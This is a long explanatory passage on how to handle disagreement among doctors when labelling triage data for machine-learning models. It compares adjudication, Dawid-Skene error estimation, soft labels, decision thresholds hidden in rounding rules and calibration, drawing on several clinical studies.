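The probability of "send" is therefore 0.0320 / (0.0320 + 0.0216), or 60%. In the next round, the algorithm recalculates the error rates, counting this patient as 0.6 of a "send" patient and 0.4 of a "home" patient. The probability of "send" falls to 49% in the second round and 26% by the seventh, so "home" becomes the more likely label even though two of the three doctors chose "send".

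The algorithm does this because it treats Z's consistent caution as error and corrects for it. After the first count, a vote to send from X or Y is eight times as likely for a "send" patient as for a "home" patient (0.80 / 0.10). For Z, the ratio is only 3.3 (1.00 / 0.30). From the second round on, the algorithm labels three of the 25 patients "send", compared with five for majority vote and 15 for the ceiling. A developer who thinks Z is right to be cautious would not want this correction. The correction also depends on who else is on the panel. If two of the three doctors were as cautious as Z, the algorithm would start from their answers and treat the third doctor's tolerance as error.

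Small choices in the method can matter too. *Fast Dawid-Skene* speeds up the calculation by replacing each case's probabilities with the most likely level before the next round. In this example, 60% would become "send" again, so the labels would match the majority vote and the algorithm would stop.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give a real example of one rater who differs from the rest. Five dentists looked for decay in X-rays of more than 3,600 teeth. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, but in another 789 only the fifth dentist saw decay. According to the fitted model, the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones.

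That conclusion depends on the method's assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes each rater behaves consistently and that, for a given true label, raters make errors independently of one another. If four dentists tend to miss the same faint signs of decay, the method gives their agreement too much weight.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the method also ignores the order of the levels and assumes all cases are equally hard. The method needs many cases at every level, too. With three doctors and three triage levels, it has to estimate 18 separate error rates, and in the COVID-19 study the rates for hospital patients would have been based on very few posts.

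With so few cases, the estimates can be too extreme. In the example above, Z said "send" for all five "send" patients, so the algorithm estimates that Z never misses one and gives "send" zero probability whenever Z says "home". Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting from a mild assumption that every rater is sometimes wrong.

A developer could avoid the algorithm by treating the most senior doctor as correct and measuring everyone else's errors against that doctor's labels. Walter and Irwig warn that this biases the error rates. Whenever the senior doctor is wrong and a junior is right, the error counts against the junior.

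### Choosing doctors whose labels a model can learn

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues judge doctors by how consistently they apply their own rules. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each rated the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record listed heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the oxygen supplied, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The consultants' agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.383.

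The researchers trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They then tested all eleven classifiers on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died. A hospital using one of these models would therefore get quite different advice depending on whose labels trained it.

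Sylolypavan and colleagues call a consultant's labels learnable if a classifier trained on some of them can predict the rest. The consultants' classifiers had F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.77. They then trained one model on the majority vote of all eleven consultants and another on the majority vote of only those whose classifiers scored above 0.70. On the Bern records, the model trained on all eleven consultants' votes had an F1 of 0.254. The model trained on the selected consultants' votes had an F1 of 0.438, which was better than almost all the single-consultant models.

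Both scores are low, since guessing between A and E at random would have scored about 0.50. Every patient had either left alive or died, and the researchers counted only A as correct for those who left alive and only E for those who died, so B, C and D were always wrong. This scoring favours labels that use the extremes, and a vote among eleven consultants may remove many of those extreme labels.

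A second experiment supports that explanation. The researchers combined each model's predictions over the five hours before a patient left or died. The consensus of learnable consultants did significantly better than the consensus of all eleven with strict cut-offs, which again required predictions near the extremes, but only slightly better with looser ones. Selecting learnable consultants helped in each comparison, but how much it helped depended heavily on the scoring.

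The learnability of a single consultant's labels was an even less reliable guide to performance on the Bern patients. The correlation was 0.51 in the first experiment, 0.64 with the strict cut-offs and −0.51 with the looser ones. Sylolypavan and colleagues take this as evidence that there may be no "super expert" whose labels are always best. With only eleven consultants, a correlation of 0.51 or −0.51 could easily be chance.

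Learnability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a doctor can be consistently wrong. A doctor who sent every patient home would be perfectly learnable. In a milder example from the study, consultants C2 and C8 were both highly learnable but used the scale very differently. C2 put two of the 60 patients at level C and six at level E, while C8 put 22 at level C and one at level E. The kappa between their classifiers on the Bern records was 0.27, so at least one classifier was often wrong. Sylolypavan and colleagues accept that such differences may reflect valid clinical judgements.

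In triage, choosing doctors by how learnable their labels are could also favour less cautious doctors. In the COVID-19 study, doctor C's labels gave the highest F1 mainly because C kept nearly everyone at home. Choosing by F1 would rank C above B, the most cautious of the three.

A developer could reduce this problem by comparing each classifier with a program that always gives that doctor's most common answer. None of the three COVID-19 classifiers would pass that test. For safety-critical systems, Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest also testing each classifier on cases that an expert panel has already solved. This would catch doctors who are consistently wrong, but it requires adjudication again.

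### Adjudication with help from language models

Language models can now narrow down which cases a doctor needs to review. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used them to check MedCalc-Bench, a test in which AI models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4, an older language model, had helped produce the original labels.

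Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each answer without seeing the original label. The researchers generally accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed, which gave labels for 887 of the 1,047 test cases. They estimate that at least 27% of the original labels were wrong or were for scores that couldn't be calculated from the notes. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the cases with the largest differences between old and new labels, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. The gap would be smaller in a random sample, because the researchers chose cases where at least one label was likely to be wrong.

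Ye and colleagues also ran the training comparison that Krause and colleagues did not. They trained two copies of a small language model in the same way on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and one with the new ones. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% accuracy on the 50 physician-checked cases, compared with 38.4% for the other copy. On related medical tests, the advantage was only about one percentage point.

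This is good evidence that correcting wrong labels can improve a model. But a risk score has a published formula, so there is usually a correct answer once the facts are clear. It is less certain that a triage recommendation has one. The five copies of Gemini could also have agreed because they made the same mistake, and only one physician checked each of the 50 cases.

The same difference between facts and judgements affects other results. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, a specialised model outperformed human adjudicators at identifying events from 1,046 interview accounts. These events, such as deaths, hospital stays and medication use, are mostly matters of fact.

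Results are more mixed when models have to match doctors' judgements. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight language models with physicians at scoring answers to clinical cases. The best model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another on three of the five tasks, but no single model did so on all five. A developer would therefore need to check a model against doctors on triage cases before using it to settle triage labels.

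### Cost, influence and cases that stay disputed

Adjudication is expensive, so Krause and colleagues used it for only a few thousand photographs. A triage developer with a limited budget could use it only for cases where at least one doctor chose "hospital".

The result may also depend on who takes part. The final consensus in the eye study was closer to the original grades of Specialist 3 (a weighted kappa of 0.91) than to those of the other two (0.82 and 0.80). Specialist 3 may have been the most accurate or the most persuasive, and we can't tell which from these figures. If one doctor has the final say, the label could similarly depend on which doctor is chosen. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk, and their weighted kappas against an adjudicated standard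 ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Having doctors submit anonymous written arguments before a live discussion might reduce the influence of rank and confidence.

Discussion can also settle a case by creating a new convention. The retina specialists found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, such as those between moderate and severe disease, and they resolved many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. They later said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. The resulting labels are more consistent, but another panel might choose different definitions.

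Some disagreements remain because the case description leaves out information the doctors need. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists reviewed the labels of 50 cases used to test AI advice on cancer treatment. One agreed with all 50 labels and the other with 34. Missing clinical information was the most common identified cause, accounting for seven of the 16 disputes. The doctors in the COVID-19 study sometimes had the same difficulty, and they could not have learned how breathless the writer of such a post was by discussing it.

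Researchers often set such cases aside. The myeloma study dropped questions that the senior haematologist couldn't answer, and Ye and colleagues left their 160 unresolved cases out of the corrected test. *AcuityBench* keeps its 217 disputed cases but leaves them out of its main accuracy scores. Physicians' agreement on those cases was barely above chance (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.86 on the other cases they rated. If a triage developer drops cases like these from the training set, the model gets no training examples of the patients doctors are least sure about.

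## Keeping every doctor's answer and setting the caution afterwards

Instead of settling or dropping a disputed case before training, a developer can keep every doctor's answer, train the model to predict how doctors would divide over a patient, and decide afterwards what share of them must want urgent care before the system recommends it. That share is the decision threshold. On this view, labels should record what the doctors said, and caution belongs in the threshold, which anyone can read and question and a hospital can change without retraining the model. A rule that rounds disagreement to a single answer changes the labels, so its effect stays in the model.

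Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, arguing that when annotators legitimately disagree, a model should learn the spread of their answers rather than treat it as a noisy measurement of one right answer.

### Training on soft labels

Suppose one doctor says home and two say GP. The soft label is 1/3 for home, 2/3 for GP and 0 for hospital. The model also gives each level a probability, q, and training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

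loss = −(1/3) × ln q(home) − (2/3) × ln q(GP) − 0 × ln q(hospital)

With an ordinary label, the chosen level has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. For this patient, majority vote and the ceiling both give the label "GP", and the floor gives "home". The table shows the loss for three possible predictions:

| Prediction (home, GP, hospital) | Loss with label "GP" | Loss with label "home" | Loss with soft label |
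|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.11 | 3.00 | 1.07 |
| 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 3.00 | 0.11 | 2.03 |

If the label is simply "GP", the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of GP, so training rewards certainty even though the doctors disagreed about the patient. The soft-label loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the share of doctors who chose each answer, and it rises if the model becomes more certain than that.

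The soft-label loss is also the average of three ordinary losses, one for each doctor: (1.10 + 0.41 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.64. A developer can therefore get the same result by entering the patient in the training set three times, once with each doctor's answer.

### The threshold hidden in a rounding rule

Take the choice between home and send again, with three doctors who each independently say "send" with probability p. As before, rounding up gives "send" with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, and rounding down with probability p³. For a majority vote, the probability is 3p² − 2p³. Given enough data, a model learns these probabilities instead of p. If it then recommends whichever option it rates above 0.5, a model trained on rounded-up labels sends the patient when

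1 − (1 − p)³ > 0.5

(1 − p)³ < 0.5

p > 1 − 0.794 = 0.206

The model therefore sends anyone whom more than about 21% of such doctors would send. With rounded-down labels, the condition is p³ > 0.5, or p > 0.794, and with a majority vote it is p > 0.5. Each rule acts as a threshold on p, although the system's settings show 0.5 in every case. The hidden threshold also moves with the size of the panel:

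| Doctors | Labels rounded up | Majority vote | Labels rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

If p were the probability that a patient needs care, then under the formula given earlier, 0.21 would mean a miss is about four times as bad as a needless referral, and 0.07 would mean it is about 12 times as bad. A developer who rounds up may never have considered either ratio.

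Doctors who read the same text don't answer fully independently, which moves the hidden thresholds closer to 0.50. If three doctors gave one shared answer half the time and answered independently otherwise, rounding up would give a threshold of 0.32 and rounding down would give 0.68.

A developer can also build caution into the loss. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalises under-triage during training so that its model leans towards more urgent levels. In a two-way choice, if the loss counts every "send" answer four times as heavily as every "home" answer, the model's output passes 0.5 when p exceeds 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, which is almost the same as rounding up. The developer chooses this weight explicitly, but must retrain the model to change it. *CRS-Triage* also sets an explicit confidence threshold below which the system can leave the decision to someone else.

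### When a developer can undo the rounding

Rounding does no lasting harm if there are two levels, plenty of data, and doctors who are alike and independent. The probability of a "send" label rises with p under every rule, so all the models rank patients in the same order. A developer can then choose a new cut-off for the model's output that cancels the rounding:

| To send when p exceeds | All answers kept | Rounded up | Majority vote | Rounded down |
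|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The data must be plentiful because the figure of 0.009 is so small. To make a model trained on rounded-down labels as cautious as one trained on rounded-up labels, the developer has to rely on differences between outputs of less than 1%. Suppose 100 patients have p = 0.1 and another 100 have p = 0.2. The doctors give about 30 "send" answers for the first group and 60 for the second, which is enough to tell the groups apart. After rounding down, the expected number of "send" labels is 0.1 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. In the COVID-19 study, rounding down left no hospital cases in the three-doctor test set, and changing the cut-off cannot restore a distinction that is missing from the labels.

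With three levels, rounding can also change the order of patients. Suppose each doctor would send one patient to hospital with probability 0.5 and otherwise keep them at home, and would send another to hospital with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a GP. More doctors want the first patient in hospital. But if the levels are coded 1, 2 and 3 and the average is rounded up, the first patient needs two hospital votes to be labelled "hospital", because each home vote offsets a hospital vote. The second needs only one. The first patient therefore gets the label 50% of the time and the second 66% of the time. No single cut-off on the hospital probability can restore the order, although a developer could in principle recover it from the model's probabilities for all three levels.

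Differences between doctors matter only if they worry about different patients. If doctor B is simply more cautious than doctor C about everyone, sicker patients still get more "send" labels under any rule. But suppose each of the three doctors has a 30% chance of saying "send" for one patient, while for another patient one doctor has an 80% chance and the other two would never say it. The average chance is higher for the first patient (30% versus 27%), but rounding up gives the second patient a "send" label more often (80% of the time versus 66%).

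The developer must also know how many doctors voted. If "send" is the majority label for 90% of similar patients, the labels might come from a single doctor who sends 90% of them, three doctors who each send 80%, or nine who each send 70%. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) prove more generally, in *How many labelers do you have?*, that nobody can recover the labellers' probabilities from majority labels without knowing the number of labellers and how their answers depend on the case, however many cases there are.

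Doctors' separate answers are often unavailable. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, measures models against one triage level per case, assigned by a nurse. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that few public medical data sets include the individual annotations.

### Majority votes and overconfident models

Cheng and colleagues, who first released their paper in 2022 and revised it in October 2026, also work out what majority labels do to a model's confidence. In their basic setting, a list of weights, θ, turns each case's features, x, into a score, θ·x. Each labeller then independently says yes with probability

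P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. The direction of θ determines which cases lie above 50%, and its length determines how quickly the probability approaches 0% or 100% as cases get further from that boundary. A model needs only the right direction to classify cases well, but it also needs the right length for its probabilities to be calibrated.

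They compare two versions of logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such weights. One version uses all m answers to each case, and the other uses only the majority vote. When the features follow a normal distribution, the results for large m are:

| | All answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Size of scores, assumed curve right | Correct | Too large, by a factor that grows as √m |
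| Variance of the direction, assumed curve right | Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| Size of scores, assumed curve wrong | Does not keep growing with m | Grows as √m |
| Variance of the direction, assumed curve wrong | Stops falling as m grows | Falls as 1/√m |

The scores become too large because a majority is more predictable than its individual members. If each labeller has a 60% chance of saying yes to a case, the chance of a majority yes is 65% with three labellers, 73% with nine and 85% with 25. A model trained on majority labels learns these higher figures. Doubling the correct scores turns a probability of 60% into 69%, and one of 80% into 94%.

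Training on majority labels also wastes information. When many doctors label each case, the majority answer is nearly certain unless each doctor is about equally likely to give either answer. With m doctors per case, only about 1/√m of the cases therefore help the model much in locating the boundary. Quadrupling the number of doctors cuts the variance of the model's estimate to a quarter if it uses all the answers, but only to a half if it uses the majority. When the model uses all the answers, the variance depends on the total number collected, so three answers for each of 1,000 patients are about as useful as one answer for each of 3,000.

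Using every answer has a larger advantage over using majority labels when most cases are easy, and almost no advantage when labellers are close to guessing on most cases. In the easiest problems, majority labels can separate the two groups so cleanly that the fitting method becomes unstable.

This all assumes the developer has the right curve linking scores to answers. If the curve is wrong, or labellers have different curves, the comparison of variances reverses. A model trained on all the answers is fitted to the wrong curve everywhere, and this error doesn't average out as more labellers join. Majority labels are less sensitive to it because they are uncertain only near the boundary, where the shape of the rest of the curve hardly matters. The majority-vote model therefore keeps improving with more labellers, while the model trained on all the answers stops improving. Cheng and colleagues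 conclude that cleaning labels by majority vote is useful in practice when nobody can model the labelling correctly. It helps with classification, but the majority-vote model's scores remain too large.

They also show that the variance falls at the faster rate of 1/m again if a developer can estimate each labeller's curve accurately and uses those curves to fit the model to all the answers. This requires a record of who gave which answer as well as the number of votes.

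Neither half of the result applies directly to a triage panel. The theory allows labellers to differ in how sharply they respond to a case, but it assumes they all reach 50% at the same cases, which isn't true of doctors with different risk attitudes. In the COVID-19 study, for example, doctor B probably reached 50% at milder symptoms than doctor C. The table also describes what happens as the number of labellers grows, but with three doctors the exaggeration is modest.

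The experiments support using all the answers. In one, 39 online workers had each sorted 108 photographs of blue birds into two similar species. Models trained on every answer made fewer errors and were better calibrated than models trained on the majority answer. In another, about 50 people had labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. More than 80% of the photographs had unanimous labels, and the two methods performed almost identically on the full set. On the 441 photographs where agreement was at most 90%, using every answer was again better.

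Recalibrating a finished model doesn't necessarily fix overconfidence, because developers usually use majority labels for that step too. The common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one number chosen to fit a set of labelled cases. Tao, Luo and colleagues tested it in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), using artificial data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the annotators' actual answers.

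The remedy is to recalibrate against individual answers. In the benchmarks that Tao and colleagues used, one randomly drawn answer per case worked as well as the full set. They also tested a method that needs only majority labels, which reduced the error by 9% to 77% compared with temperature scaling. Their best method with full sets of answers reduced it by 55% to 87%. Their medical tests used real images of skin lesions but artificial annotations based on mistakes dermatologists tend to make.

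### Experiments with soft labels

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on pairs of sentences where annotators judged whether one followed from the other, texts rated for politeness, and photographs chosen to include many ambiguous ones. They trained small classifiers of the same design on each kind of label and repeated each comparison with ten random starts.

The table includes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' shares. It equals the cross-entropy loss minus the lowest possible loss, so the first prediction in the earlier table has a divergence of 1.07 − 0.64 = 0.43.

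| Data | Answers per case | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy differed significantly only on sentence pairs, but divergence fell significantly on all three. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in divergence as 32%, but their printed values give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Measuring divergence also favours soft labels, because soft-label training minimises it directly.

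A fairer test is whether the model is most uncertain about the cases that divided the annotators. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose by an average of 61%. On the sentence pairs, it rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether soft labels help merely by making a model less certain about everything. The test compared them with label smoothing on the same sentence pairs. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the options. With a stronger language model than Singh and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with soft labels. None of five strengths of smoothing raised the correlation above 0.49. The benefit therefore came from information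 about which cases were disputed, and smoothing can't supply that.

The accuracy gained by keeping every answer seems to depend on how ambiguous the cases are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of better majority labels from the further effect of keeping the whole spread of answers. Keeping the spread added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points to accuracy on a set of ambiguous images. The gain was smaller on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that are mostly easy to read.

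There is less evidence from medicine. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) resembles triage in that it predicts ordered levels, here the severity of damage to the vocal folds. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores order. If every doctor says home, it penalizes a prediction of 80% home and 20% GP as much as one of 80% home and 20% hospital. The paper adapts methods designed for ordered levels to use soft labels, and the soft versions were better calibrated than the originals. When the models could leave their least certain cases to specialists, one soft version also had the lowest error rate across most deferral rates.

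An older comparison shows that keeping the answers isn't enough if the training method discards them. Lemay, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty*, trained models to outline grey and white matter in spinal cord scans and multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Four experts had outlined each spinal scan and seven each brain scan. The researchers combined the outlines in three ways:

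- They averaged the experts' outlines.
- They picked one expert's outline at random in each round of training.
- They used STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates a single outline and, like Dawid and Skene's method, each expert's reliability.

They then trained a conventional model and a "soft" model on each version. The conventional method rounds every label to yes or no, which turns an average back into a majority vote. The soft method keeps the fractions and uses a different loss. The conventional models were overconfident however the researchers combined the outlines. Their average calibration errors were 16.2% on the spinal scans and 20.4% on the brain scans, compared with 2.9% and 2.4% for the soft models.

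But averaging the outlines for the soft method made the models underconfident, and they overstated how much the experts disagreed. STAPLE and random selection gave better calibration. Part of the apparent underconfidence may come from the scoring, because Lemay and colleagues measured calibration against STAPLE's yes-or-no outlines, but a separate comparison with the experts' actual disagreement supported the same conclusion. Averaging was most accurate on the brain scans and STAPLE on the spinal scans, so the study doesn't support a general rule for combining answers.

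### Predicting which patients will divide doctors

Keeping the answers also lets a developer train a model to find patients who need a second opinion. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did this with graded photographs of the retina. They measured disagreement as the probability that two answers drawn at random from a case's grades would differ:

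disagreement = 1 − Σ (share of doctors choosing each grade)²

For a patient with one home vote and two GP votes, this is 1 − (1/9 + 4/9) = 0.44.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the obvious way to predict disagreement overestimates it when doctors have information that the model lacks. That method trains a classifier on the share of doctors who gave each answer, then calculates disagreement from its predictions. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical data in the model's input, but the doctors also see their medical histories. Every doctor would send everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The classifier predicts that half of the answers will be "send", which gives a disagreement of 0.5, although the doctors never disagree about a patient. A model trained directly on each patient's disagreement would predict zero.

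The direct method also worked slightly better in practice. Its AUC for identifying disputed photographs was 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. The researchers then ranked a smaller set of adjudicated photographs by how far individual doctors' grades were from the adjudicated grade. The direct model's ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers' rankings were about as accurate as one based on four.

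For triage, this suggests training two models on the same answers, one to recommend a level and one to flag patients for review. A developer who has stored only rounded labels can't train the second model.

### From a spread of diagnoses to a risk

Even a well-trained model loses its knowledge of uncertainty if the system passes on only its most likely answer. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, illustrate this with a hypothetical patient who has chest discomfort. A model gives probabilities for five causes, and a table gives the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for patients with each cause. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of such events among 1,000 patients with the same model output:

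| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest | Events per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar disease | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic tear | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.7 |

Reflux is the most likely cause, and patients with reflux have a risk of 0.1%. But this patient may have something else. The risk across all five causes is 5.57%, more than fifty times as high, and over a third of it comes from a diagnosis with a probability of 4%.

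Confidence in the top answer isn't enough to determine a patient's risk. Two patients might each have a 70% chance of a condition with a 1% risk. If the remaining 30% belongs to a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a 90% risk for the other, their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%.

Humpherys and Jones accept training on single labels, because a model trained that way with cross-entropy can still learn sensible probabilities. But they object to choosing models by accuracy, to systems that export only the top label, and to reference labels that someone has already reduced to one answer. A majority-vote triage label is a reference label of this kind.

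The calculation needs probabilities of diagnoses, and a triage vote doesn't provide them. A vote for "hospital" could mean that the doctor suspects an aortic tear or only wants a blood test. To estimate risk this way, a developer would have to ask doctors what they think is wrong and how likely it is, as the COVID-19 study did for a single disease. The calculation also assumes that everyone with the same diagnosis has the same risk, which is doubtful if one patient is 30 and another is 85.

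### Weak points of a threshold on votes

Three votes give a poor estimate of how doctors in general would vote. If 20% of doctors would send a patient, a panel of three has no "send" votes 51% of the time, which makes the soft label 0%, and one "send" vote 38% of the time, which makes it 33%. Kohli varied the number of annotators per sentence pair and found that about ten were enough for most of the improvement in matching the annotators' vote shares, while learning which cases were disputed took 20 to 50 annotators. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ in other tasks, but most data sets in the field have only three to five annotators per case.

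The objection is less serious for the model's average calibration than for any single label. A model pools similar patients, so errors in their labels partly cancel. That is why one random answer per case was enough for recalibration in the tests by Tao and colleagues. This works only if there are many similar patients. The COVID-19 study had few hospital cases to pool, and keeping every doctor's answer wouldn't have added more cases.

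The share of doctors who vote to send a patient also isn't the patient's probability of harm, because the votes already include the doctors' caution. A threshold on votes can add to that caution or partly offset it, but can't replace it. If all three doctors on a panel send any patient whose risk of serious illness is above 5%, patients with risks of 10% and 90% both get three votes, and no threshold on votes can separate them. To set all the caution through the threshold, a developer needs labels that don't already include any, such as doctors' estimates of risk or records of what later happened to the patients.

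Even a threshold on risk may not suit every clinic. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical model developed where 10% of breast lesions belong to the more suspicious of two categories. The model gives one lesion a 30% chance of being in that category. In a clinic where 40% of lesions belong to it, the same image should give a 72% chance, which raises the estimated risk of cancer from 2.5% to 4.6%. If the clinic uses the model unchanged, the estimate stays at 2.5%, and a threshold of 3% would miss the lesion.

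Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and keeping every doctor's answer doesn't help them do it. Software that recommends the more probable of two options uses a threshold of 0.5, which treats a missed emergency and a needless referral as equally bad.

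## What the disagreement consists of and who should choose the risk attitude

Doctors may disagree because one of them has made a mistake, because the information supports more than one estimate of the patient's risk, or because they don't weigh a miss against a needless referral in the same way. The best way to handle the labels depends on which cause is most common:

| Main cause | Typical sign | Handling that suits it |
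|---|---|---|
| Error | A doctor changes the answer after a second look or a colleague's comment | Adjudication, or estimated error rates |
| Uncertainty about the patient | Doctors give different risks, even after discussing the case | Soft labels, or more information about the patient |
| Risk attitude | Doctors agree on the risk but not on what to do | Labels that record the risk, and a threshold that somebody chooses openly |

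Rounding and majority vote treat all three causes alike. The dispute over labelling rules is therefore partly about facts, some of which researchers have measured.

### Doctors who agree about the illness but not about triage

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a long-term lung disease whose symptoms sometimes flare up. *A machine learning approach to triaging patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (Swaminathan, Qirko and colleagues, 2017) had nine specialists assess the same 101 simulated patients. The doctors judged whether each patient was having a flare-up and chose one of four levels of care: no further care, usual treatment with another check in a day or two, a call to the doctor, or the emergency room. One doctor sent 63% of the patients to the emergency room, while another decided that 32% needed no further care.

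The doctors agreed much more about flare-ups than about triage. When the researchers left each doctor's own vote out of the majority, the best doctor matched it for 93% of patients on flare-ups but only 62% on triage. Part of this gap arises because triage had four options, which allow more disagreement than the two for flare-ups. With the doctors' own votes included, the best match was 95% on flare-ups and 74% on triage. The triage figure rose to 87% when the researchers merged the four levels into a yes-or-no question about whether the patient needed a doctor or the emergency room.

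Risk attitude is one of several possible explanations for the remaining gap. Two of the nine doctors diagnosed flare-ups about equally often, yet one thought 32% of patients needed no further care and the other only 11%. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that belief in some other diagnosis may partly explain this difference. The two doctors may also have diagnosed flare-ups in different patients, or disagreed about how dangerous a flare-up was.

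These differences affected the training labels more than the test labels. Each of the 2,400 training cases had only one doctor's label, so the label depended partly on which doctor happened to receive the case.

### Skill and caution among radiologists

Researchers need to know what happened to the patients afterwards to separate doctors' risk attitude from their skill. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) uses 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US health service for veterans. These departments assign X-rays to radiologists almost at random, so differences in the patients can't explain much of the difference between radiologists. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

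Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. They counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed less, so some must have been worse at telling who was ill.

The researchers then fitted a model to estimate each radiologist's accuracy and how bad each considered a missed pneumonia compared with an unnecessary diagnosis. On average, the radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad, with a ratio of 5.60 at the 10th percentile and 7.91 at the 90th. By the formula for the decision threshold, a radiologist at the 10th percentile would diagnose pneumonia when its probability exceeds about 15%, and one at the 90th when it exceeds about 11%, so most of the radiologists had fairly similar risk attitudes.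 Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in their decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

Low skill can look like caution. Suppose two radiologists each read the same 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia, and both think a miss is as bad as seven needless diagnoses. They should diagnose anyone whose risk is above 1/8, or 12.5%. Each sorts the X-rays into a suspicious group and a clear one:

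| Radiologist | Suspicious X-rays | Pneumonia among them | Clear X-rays | Pneumonia among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 150 | 90 (60%) | 850 | 10 (1.2%) |
| Less accurate | 350 | 75 (21%) | 650 | 25 (3.8%) |

Both radiologists are right to diagnose everyone in their suspicious group. Although they have the same risk attitude, the less accurate one makes more than twice as many diagnoses and still misses 25 patients, while the more accurate one misses 10.

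On a triage panel, rounding up would give the most influence to a doctor like the less accurate radiologist. Dawid and Skene's method would give less weight to that doctor's votes to send patients, but it would do the same to an accurate doctor who was simply more afraid of a miss. A developer might instead adjust each doctor's votes so that they all send the same share of patients. Chan and colleagues show that forcing radiologists to diagnose at the same rate can make results worse, because a less accurate radiologist has good reason to diagnose more. The same objection applies to adjusting votes.

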